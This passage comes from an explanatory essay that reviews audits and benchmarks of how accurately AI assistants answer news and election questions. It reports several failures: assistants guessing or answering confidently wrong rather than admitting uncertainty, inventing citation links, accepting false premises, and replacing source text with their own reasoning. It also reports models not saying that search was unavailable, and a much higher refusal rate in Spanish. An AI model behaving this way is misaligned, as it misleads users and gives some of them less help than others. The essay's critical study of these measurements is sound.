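The share of answers with a significant issue of any kind ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Each broadcaster graded about 120 core answers, and chance alone would rarely produce so wide a spread in samples of that size. Assistants may do worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may grade more harshly. The EBU trained its graders with worked examples but didn't publish how often two graders agreed about the same answer, so we can't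 tell how much each explanation contributes to the spread.

Project teams rechecked every significant issue that a grader had flagged. This would have removed many false alarms, but it is a poor way to find errors that the grader missed.

The graders' employers also had a stake in the result. The EBU used the findings to call for more control over how AI companies use its members' work, and to ask regulators to consider how prominent public broadcasters' content is in AI answers. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. This interest could affect the many judgement calls between "some" and "significant", especially on the criteria that concern a broadcaster's reputation. For example, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, a mistake that probably mattered more to SVT than to the person asking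 about Orbán. The interest can't have affected the finding about the pope, which anyone can verify.

Assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. This fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that developers reward guessing. Journalists also reported that fully checking a single answer could take hours, far longer than the one minute assumed in the previous section's example. If a proper check takes even half an hour, hardly any answers to everyday questions are worth checking.

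### Did the assistants improve?

The 51% and the 45% are not comparable, because the second study added 21 broadcasters. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362) to 37% (of 237). The share with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share with context problems fell from 22% to 13%.

The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, and the drop could be chance with samples this small. Most of the improvement came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, perhaps because it ran on GPT-4o in both rounds.

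The conditions also changed. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made the second round's results worse. But the second round's questions included fewer developing stories, which should have made the results better. The overall improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe models from spring 2025, and ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published them. They are still a good catalogue of the mistakes assistants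 make with news, but they are a poor guide to how often current assistants make them.

In Elliott's report, the BBC suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations. That would address both the conflict of interest and the delay. Metaxa and Engler (2026) similarly called for continuous monitoring in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*.

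### Tracing a quotation to its article

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a higher failure rate on a narrower task. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

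The tools rarely declined to answer when they could not find the article. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Several tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation.

This is good evidence about misattribution in early 2025, but it does not mean that assistants got 60% of news questions wrong. People rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. An assistant that fails this task might still describe the article's events correctly, as Claude usually did with BBC stories in the test by Suzgun and colleagues.

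### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

An answer about a voter registration deadline is easier to grade than an account of a trade war, because official sources give the right answer. In an early test in 2024, expert raters judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Meta's Llama 2 told them that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

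Researchers at States United, an American group that works on election administration, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries how to register, when to vote and who was running (*AI and Elections*, 2026). In September and October 2025 they collected 497 answers covering six states, and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026 they collected 402 answers, nearly all about three of those states, and found no factual errors.

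Part of that zero is mechanical. Around 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries of election questions with bare lists of links, and a list of links contains no claim that could be wrong. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing took this form, as did many of the others from Google. ChatGPT kept writing prose, so its zero tells us more. (The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and it mentioned accuracy and making money. A model has no special knowledge of its maker's motives, so this is weak evidence about Google's reasons.)

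The zero also depends on how States United defined an error. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. They coded these answers as incomplete rather than inaccurate because the candidates it did name were real. But a voter reading such a list may well wrongly conclude that nobody else is running. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website, where the voter could have checked, in only 39.4% of its answers.

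In October a different audit found many more errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported interim results from a study that Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and gathered 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

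In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In a separate count, 5.9% of answers could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. This second measure is more useful for judging harm, and few audits include anything like it. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

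About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have lost the chance to register.

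The assistants gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A non-response is better than a wrong deadline, but it leaves Spanish speakers with less help than English speakers.

The day before the election, McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR had also run its own test, in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pressed. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, while Microsoft and Meta replied with general statements.

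Apart from the companies' objections, the findings call for caution because Gardner does not identify the graders or give the size of the October sample, and she names the assistants by product but not by model version. The choice of questions also had a political slant, since one set dealt with attacks on Democratic candidates and there was no matching set for Republicans. This slant should have little effect on the grading of answers about registration deadlines.

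ChatGPT made no errors in February and erred in one answer in ten in October, but these results could differ even if ChatGPT had not got any worse. The February researchers asked a short list of standard questions, mostly about three states. The October researchers used the clipped phrasing of real searches and asked about races across the country, close to an election, when search results include both old and new deadlines. They also explicitly counted outdated facts.

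The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, used a design that would make such differences easier to trace. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) put 20 questions about each of ten states to six named models, in English and in Spanish, for a total of 400 answers per model. Fifteen of the 20 questions were ordinary and five concerned disputed claims. Keeping the two sets apart prevents an auditor from raising or lowering the error rate just by changing the mix.

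Even a careful set of questions may not reproduce what voters see. If an assistant adapts its answers to the user, an audit from a fresh account measures the answers a new user would get. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, political scientists at MIT said it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias.

### How 36% becomes 90%

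Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection".

If failing on accuracy means containing a factual error, the two figures together imply that at least 54% of all the election answers failed only on bias or choice of sources. Both are worth measuring, but reasonable graders disagree about them much more than about a date. The 90% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many false beliefs the answers would cause.

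The 36% should also be read with care, because it counts whole answers that contain a mistake. If an answer makes eleven factual claims and each is 96% likely to be right, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.96¹¹, or about 36%. Long answers are therefore more likely to contain a mistake than short ones, even if their claims are equally reliable, and the mistake may be in a detail the reader did not ask about.

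Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives Forum AI's accuracy scores as 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. These average about 71%, while the election answers imply about 64%, so the scores probably cover a different set of questions. ChatGPT also did better than Claude in the voting study, which makes their ranking here a little more believable. But with search on, Claude got about nine in ten of Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice questions right. Both results could be right, because a multiple-choice answer has no surrounding detail to get wrong.

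It is also unclear how far the grades reflect human judgement. Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, describes more than 12,500 "expert-judged" responses, which could mean that experts read every answer or that they set standards for an AI grader to apply. The second method is much cheaper and can work well if people check a sample of the grades. Forum AI also has a commercial reason to show that AI models need evaluating, just as the broadcasters have a reason to show that AI companies mistreat their work.

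Headlines can also exaggerate by quoting the worst result. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". This maximum could come from one weak assistant or one hard question, so we can't infer from it what a typical voter would have read.

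### Do AI summaries match the pages they cite?

Google's AI Overviews come with links, so an auditor can check each summary against its own sources without independently establishing the truth. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did this at Washington University in St. Louis for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and got 7,583 summaries. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages.

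The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the sources disagreed with one another on the remaining 1.4%. In one example, the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon according to the summary, but according to the source it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The researchers had people check the model's grading, which is this study's main strength over the other large ones. Two annotators relabelled 100 claims the model had graded, and their agreed labels matched the model's in 98 cases. The sample included 20 claims for each of five labels, so the failing grades got a thorough check. But the model gave the most common label, "clear" support, to nearly 83,000 claims, and the annotators checked only 20 of them. If 5% of those claims lacked support, the overall share of unsupported claims would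 rise from 11% to about 15%.

Other problems inflated the figure. The researchers did not collect pages from YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and similar sites, so they marked a claim as unsupported even if one of those pages contained it. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

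The study measures how faithfully Google's system summarises its sources. As with any check against sources, this is only part of whether the summaries are right, since the sources may be wrong and unsupported claims may be true.

The unit of counting matters even more here than in the election audits. One claim in nine lacked support, but 58% of the summaries contained at least one such claim, because a typical summary makes about a dozen claims. The difference in units probably explains much of the gap with a study commissioned by the *New York Times*, which found that 37% to 56% of answers, depending on the model, had sources that did not support them. States United cite these figures as error rates, but some of the unsupported answers may have been correct.

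Political news did better than the headline result suggests. The cited pages supported 93.7% of claims in the politics category, and a summary appeared for only 7.5% of political searches. The EBU had left AI Overviews out of its audit partly because they so often failed to appear for its questions. Across all subjects, however, a summary appeared for 64.7% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the rest, so someone who types "why did the council close the bridge" is much more likely to get one than someone who types "eastgate bridge".

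### Compared with what?

The calculation in the previous section needs both the assistants' error rate and what people would have believed if they had used the old sources. The audits provide very little evidence about the second. The EBU accepts that all news organisations make occasional errors of the kind it measured, and argues that they have processes for correcting them. But it did not ask its 271 journalists to grade ordinary news articles, or the first page of Google results, by the same criteria. Some of those would surely have failed on context or on the separation of opinion from fact. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, argued in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that any assessment of AI tools should compare them with existing search options, which were never perfect either.

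The Tow Center test can't show how much better Google would do than the AI assistants on a random excerpt. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar deliberately chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first three results, so Google's perfect score was guaranteed.

Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, but of sources rather than answers. On a published credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, while those on the first page of results for the same searches averaged 0.65. Social media and similar platforms made up 14% of the AI Overviews' citations and 41% of the first-page links. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search returns, but it used a coarser rating.

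The summary draws on somewhat better sources than the links below it, which include more Facebook posts and YouTube videos, but the system adds or changes up to one claim in nine. People who scroll down read the source's own words, and whether they end up better informed than people who read the summary depends on which links they choose.

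## Automated tests on same-day news

The broadcasters' audit mostly left out stories that were still developing. Suzgun and colleagues avoided this by having software write new questions every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, the software collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions per service, in that service's language, about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six AI systems answered all 2,100 questions, using their makers' own web search.

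Each question had five options, none of which was "I don't know". The four wrong options were near misses, such as a number close to the right one or a claim credited to the wrong person.

### Scores with and without the options

| System | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
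| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini (older and smaller) | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

At these rates, Gemini 3 Flash gets about one question in 22 wrong and GPT-5 about one in seven. The best systems do much better than earlier ones did, though the tests' questions are too different for an exact comparison. On RealTimeQA, a test based on weekly English-language news quizzes, the best systems with search got about 60% right in 2022 and a little over 80% by 2024.

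Because people don't normally give an assistant five answers to choose from, on 6 April the researchers ran a day's questions both with and without the options. The systems got 86.9% right with the options and 70 to 71% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Accuracy fell by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. The ranking of the systems stayed the same.

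A rough calculation shows why the options help so much. With search switched off, the systems still picked the right option about 57% of the time. If an assistant fails to find the answer to 30% of the questions and then picks correctly on 57% of those, it will score 87% with the options (70 + 17) and 70% without them, which almost exactly matches the actual results. On this reading, multiple choice turns more than half of the failures into correct answers.

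The graders marked 30% of replies to open questions as incorrect, including replies in which the assistant wrote that it could not find the answer. The rate of false answers was therefore below 30%, but the exact rate is unknown because the published totals do not separate the two kinds of reply. The rate of false answers is not comparable with the EBU's 45%, which covers more than factual errors.

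### Finding the wrong page

Without search, GPT-5's score on the English questions fell by 31 points and Grok 4's fell by 46. Grok's errors rose from fewer than one to about twelve a day, out of 25 questions. It had the best English score with search and one of the worst without it, so its lead came from finding pages rather than what it had learned in training.

The two main causes of error, retrieval failure (38.8%) and source divergence (32.7%), both concern which pages the assistant found. Misreading the right page caused only 3.3% of the errors, or 49 of the 12,600 answers. Another 8.2% came from systems replacing what a page reported with their own reasoning. This was especially common with Gemini 3 Pro, where it caused 21.2% of the errors.

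A further 9.2% were formatting mistakes, some of which would not have misled anyone. For example, GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but submitted option A.

Retrieval failed most often on village-level incidents, local administration and people whom the English-language media rarely cover. The Velmouth bridge is a story of this kind. Source divergence took several forms. The assistant sometimes used a page in another language or one with a different scope, such as crude oil imports instead of all imports. When asked what a particular person had said, an assistant without the article might substitute general knowledge of the subject.

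Some of these wrong answers were out of date. When asked how many people the Moroccan authorities had evacuated from the flooded city of Ksar el-Kebir, GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, presumably an earlier count. BBC Arabic's figure was about 180,000. Because 50,000 was not among the options, GPT-5 chose 10,000, which none of its sources supported. The researchers put only 1.8% of errors in a separate category for confused or outdated times, but they acknowledge that they counted many such errors under source divergence.

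At least one of the published examples is a hallucination in the narrow sense. One question was about when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe after a school shooting in British Columbia. Gemini 3 Pro's sources did not give that time. They did say that the shooting began at 13:20 and that the lockdown lasted more than two hours, and from this Gemini calculated an answer of about 15:30. According to the BBC, he heard nothing until after 17:00.

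This also helps explain why systems that cited pages more often were not reliably more accurate. In cases of source divergence, an assistant may link to a relevant page that supports the wrong answer. When asked how many people watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl, Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million and cited five outlets, but the BBC had reported 125 million. Gemini's reasoning also included a figure of 128.2 million from the ratings company Nielsen. The test counted the BBC's figure as correct, though the five links did not establish which number was right.

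The number of links per answer might be a better indicator of accuracy than whether an answer has any links. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate system, averaged 4.0 links, and GPT-4o mini, the least accurate, averaged 1.3. This is only weak evidence, because a better search could produce both more links and better answers.

### Why Hindi came last

All six systems did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 88.9 to 91.3% for the other services. A question about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant mariners shows one way this happened. The options were 5, 7, 10, 12 and 15%, and BBC Hindi's figure of 7% counted as correct. GPT-5 understood the question but answered 10%, citing an Indian website that put the share at about 10%, in line with the 10 to 12% in English-language maritime reports.

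It is less clear whether GPT-5 was wrong. The question named no source, and two of the "wrong" options matched figures in the maritime press, so a shipping expert might have failed it too. Part of the Hindi gap may reflect disagreement between sources rather than false answers. That explanation doesn't apply to a village incident that only local journalists reported.

The results without search are good evidence that the problem lies mainly in retrieval. With search off, the systems got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about as many as in English. Turning search on helped less in Hindi, adding as little as 15 percentage points (for GPT-5), compared with at least 31 in English.

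Suzgun and colleagues suspect a bias towards English sources. When answering Hindi questions, the systems cited English Wikipedia slightly more than any Hindi news outlet (3.1% of citations, against 2.2% for Aaj Tak). This can't be the whole explanation, because English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sources for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, and accuracy in those languages was around 90%. The search engines may have more trouble finding or ranking Hindi pages, or English-language coverage may match Hindi local news less closely.

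Two features of the test probably widened the gap. BBC Hindi published more stories about local affairs, transport and education, and the systems did worse on these topics in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages more than it would in Delhi. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap without closing it, but nobody repeated the test from India.

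### Questions that contain a mistake

People misremember names and mix up events, so the researchers also tested false-premise questions. They used four days of US and Canadian news and gave each question one subtle error. They added a sixth option, such as "none of the above", which was always the correct choice. Four of the systems each answered 100 of these questions.

One question asked for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr. and referred to his recent death at 84. The man who had died was his father, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson. The options included the father's birth name, Jesse Louis Burns, and the name he took after his stepfather adopted him, Jesse Louis Jackson. GPT-5 chose Jesse Louis Jackson and gave the son's birth name as Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., which was correct. But it did not mention that the son was alive, so a user who had confused the two men would have gone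 on believing that the son was dead.

| System | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct sixth option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On ordinary questions, these four systems scored between 88 and 96%. GPT-5's score of 19% is close to the 17% expected from random guessing among six options. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. The researchers suggest that such systems search for pages that fit the user's version of events instead of checking whether that version is right.

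The assistants did not always both notice the mistake and choose the right option. In at least 32 questions, Claude noticed the mistake but still chose one of the first five options. At least 11 times, Grok chose the sixth option, the right one, without pointing out the mistake. It may have found no support for the other five.

The researchers interpret Claude's result as a failure to find the right answer after spotting the deception, but it could also be due to the scoring. Another question asked what percentage of the Project 2025 policies the White House had begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC had reported 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. An assistant that answered 53% and corrected the attribution would have told the user everything they needed, yet this test would have marked it wrong. The column showing the share of mistakes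 noticed is therefore more useful for judging what people end up believing.

With 100 questions per system, the nine-point gap between Gemini and Claude could be chance, but GPT-5 did too much worse for chance to explain. The questions were deliberately misleading, so the scores don't show how often ordinary mistakes in a question lead to false answers. All the questions were in English.

Anthropic's own test of later models had less alarming results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model rejected 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Even the best of these models accepted one false premise in five. The questions differed from those put to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so these rates can't show improvement since that model.

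### How far the February results apply

BBC stories make a test like this easier, because search engines index them well and other outlets often cover the same news. An assistant that correctly answers 95% of questions about BBC stories could do much worse on questions about stories in the *Velmouth Courier*.

A test's difficulty also depends on its questions. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), another test based on recent news, excludes any question that a model could guess from earlier knowledge or that a single Google search would easily answer. Its questions require several searches and some reasoning. The same assistant should therefore score lower on LiveNewsBench than on the BBC questions, and the lower score would not mean that it is less reliable for everyday use.

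Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the BBC questions and took the test. It came first by less than a point, and the researchers accept that it may have found its own phrasing slightly easier. They corrected four faulty answer keys, which had little effect on the totals. Other questions were debatable. For example, the BBC put the average audience of *Dawson's Creek* at about six million, but Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from figures for each season and was marked wrong for choosing five million.

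Like the audits, the test doesn't compare the assistants with what they replace. The researchers had hoped to ask people the same questions but couldn't run both tests at once.

The ranking is also out of date. GPT-5 dated from August 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 before the test began. Age alone doesn't explain GPT-5's low position, because Grok 4 was a month older and came second. Google and OpenAI have since released Gemini 4 and GPT-6, although the reliance on search probably remains.

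### Right, wrong and unanswered

General knowledge tests give a longer record of how models have changed and, unlike five-option questions, can show whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Early results were poor. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong answers to about three-quarters of the questions in SimpleQA.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so wrong answers lower the score but declining to answer does not. This is one version of the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

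The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

The table breaks down the results of three leading models. The accuracy figures are published, and the rest are calculated from accuracy and the net score, so the last column could be off by a few points.

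| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

When the test began in November 2025, the leading models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By December 2026, Fable 5.2 was right more than six times as often as it was wrong. The December results use a revised set of questions, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But the revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

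A model can have the highest accuracy and still give more false answers than another model. In the April results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but came third on the net score, and it was wrong on 37% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with a net score of 33. Its accuracy was no higher than 56%, so it was wrong on at most 23% of the questions.

The contrast was sharper in December. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answered fewer than 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 12% for Fable 5.2. But Gemini's net score was lower than Fable's, so Gemini can't have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly. Someone who can look up the missing answers elsewhere might prefer Gemini, while someone who wants as many questions answered as possible might prefer Fable.

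A low hallucination rate can also result from a lack of knowledge. In September, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's results was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). A model that size can hold few specialist facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

Refusals also affect results in multilingual tests. Claude Mythos Preview answered difficult questions in twelve languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test's makers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that it was wrong on 12.1% and said it was unsure on 55.2%. It can't have been right on more than about 33%, so it is fair to describe the same result as a good error rate or as poor accuracy.

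A new version of a model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. Suppose an old version gets 50 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, while a new version gets 58 right, gets 19 wrong and declines 23. Accuracy rises by eight points, but the number of false answers nearly doubles. The net score falls from 40 to 39, and the hallucination rate rises from 20% to 45%. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

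These results do not apply directly to same-day news. They concern facts that a model could have learned in training, whereas an assistant needs search to find out about today's events. They are still relevant when the search fails, because a model that tends to guess about obscure points of law may also guess why a council closed a bridge that morning.

### What developers report about their own models

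Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. Some of the test results come from real conversations, so they are closer to everyday use than exam results are.

For its GPT-5 system card in 2025, OpenAI measured errors in ChatGPT conversations with web browsing available. GPT-4o made at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of its answers. The figure was 22.0% for o3 (an earlier reasoning model), 11.6% for the standard version of GPT-5, and 4.8% for GPT-5's "thinking" version, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers.

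The improvement between some of these models is smaller when measured by individual claims. GPT-4o got 12.9% of its claims wrong and standard GPT-5 got 9.6% wrong, a fall of about a quarter. The share of answers with a major error fell by almost half, so GPT-5 seems to have improved most on serious mistakes.

Error rates from different cards are not comparable enough to form a single trend. According to AIgazine's report on the later GPT-5.2 card, the thinking version of GPT-5 had errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. In GPT-5's own card, the rates for the same version were 4.5% and 4.8%. The rate for claims fell between the two cards while the rate for answers rose, so OpenAI must have changed the questions, the grading or the model. Within the later card, progress was uneven. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5, with major errors in 8.8% of answers, but the figure fell to 5.8% with GPT-5.2.

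The most recent system cards contain less information about how often users receive false answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the new model on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user reported. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it deliberately chose hard cases. Because the cases came from older models' errors, the test also favours any new model over those models.

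OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark probably has little to do with news, because the accompanying text describes a threefold drop in false claims about the model's own capabilities, which matches those numbers. Such claims, for example that the model can send an email when it can't, are a different problem from inventing a council vote. Anthropic reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 since Sonnet 4.6, but that summary gives no rate.

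One test in the Astra card is closer to the problem of missing news. OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as Astra. If an assistant tells the resident of Velmouth that it couldn't search, they know to check the *Courier*. Without that warning, the assistant may tell them, based on its training text, that the bridge is staying open.

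## Tests that ask about false claims already in circulation

Some testers start from a story they know to be false and check whether an assistant repeats it, whereas the BBC questions were about events that reporters had covered. Suppose a website invents a report that the mayor of Velmouth took money from a ferry company before the vote on the bridge. A tester would ask a neutral question (did the mayor take the money?) and a leading one that assumes the story is true (why did the mayor take it?). Some audits also use hostile prompts. The tester then codes each answer as a debunk, a repetition or a non-response.

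These tests are easier to grade than the broadcasters' audit, because the grader mainly needs to know whether one story is true. But if assistants repeated 30% of the false stories in a test, that would not mean 30% of their answers about the news are false, since most of the questions people ask are not about invented stories. And when every claim in a test is false, an assistant that denied everything would get a perfect score.

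### NewsGuard's monitor

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run tests like this since 2024. Ten leading assistants repeated false claims in response to 35% of its prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% to 0%.

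The fall in non-responses accounts for much of the doubling. Out of every 100 prompts in August 2024, the assistants answered 69 and repeated the falsehood in 18, which is 26% of the answers they gave. A year later they answered all 100 and repeated the falsehood in 35, so the error rate among answered prompts rose by about a third. Debunks also rose, from 51% to 65% of prompts.

| Round | Repeated | Non-response | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of answered prompts |
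| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Even the rise of a third may not be real, because the rate varies widely from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a repetition rate of 20%, a month before the 35%. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025 instead, the headline rate would have risen from 18% to 20%, and the rate among answered prompts would have fallen from 26% to 21%.

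The rate is so unstable because the tests use few claims. The August 2025 round used ten claims and three styles of prompt, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), so each assistant got about 30 prompts. A single claim that misled every assistant in every style would add ten percentage points to the rate. The rate also changes with the news. NewsGuard blamed the high rate in June 2025 on a surge of breaking stories, including the start of the Israel-Iran war. The series is good evidence that assistants stopped declining to answer, but weak evidence that they got worse at telling true stories from false ones.

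Scores for single assistants are even less certain. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which would be three and five answers out of 30. Perplexity had no failures in August 2024 but failed almost half the time in August 2025, and NewsGuard could not explain the increase. Yet *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that Perplexity cited a higher proportion of highly credible sources than the other assistants in its test. Both findings could be right, because the questions differed and one bad page among several good ones can introduce a false claim.

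NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at "more than 28%" in January 2026, for eleven assistants and ten claims. The public summary does not give the non-response rate, so the rate among answered prompts may have been higher. NewsGuard repeated the test in May 2026, but that public summary gives no rate, and readers have to request the full report.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these results, because a high failure rate helps to sell its products. It supplies data that AI companies can use as guardrails, according to its press release for the August audit (NewsGuard, 2025), and its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* promotes filters that "completely" detox AI models. NewsGuard may still have coded the answers correctly, but it also chose the claims, and with only ten of them the choice has a large effect on the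 result.

### Is declining to answer a failure?

NewsGuard has changed how it scores chatbots that don't answer. Its first audit, in 2024, put avoiding the question and debunking the claim in one category, "No Misinformation", according to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Its later "fail rate" counts non-responses as failures. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of acceptable responses fell from 82% to 65% under the first rule but rose from 51% to 65% under the second.

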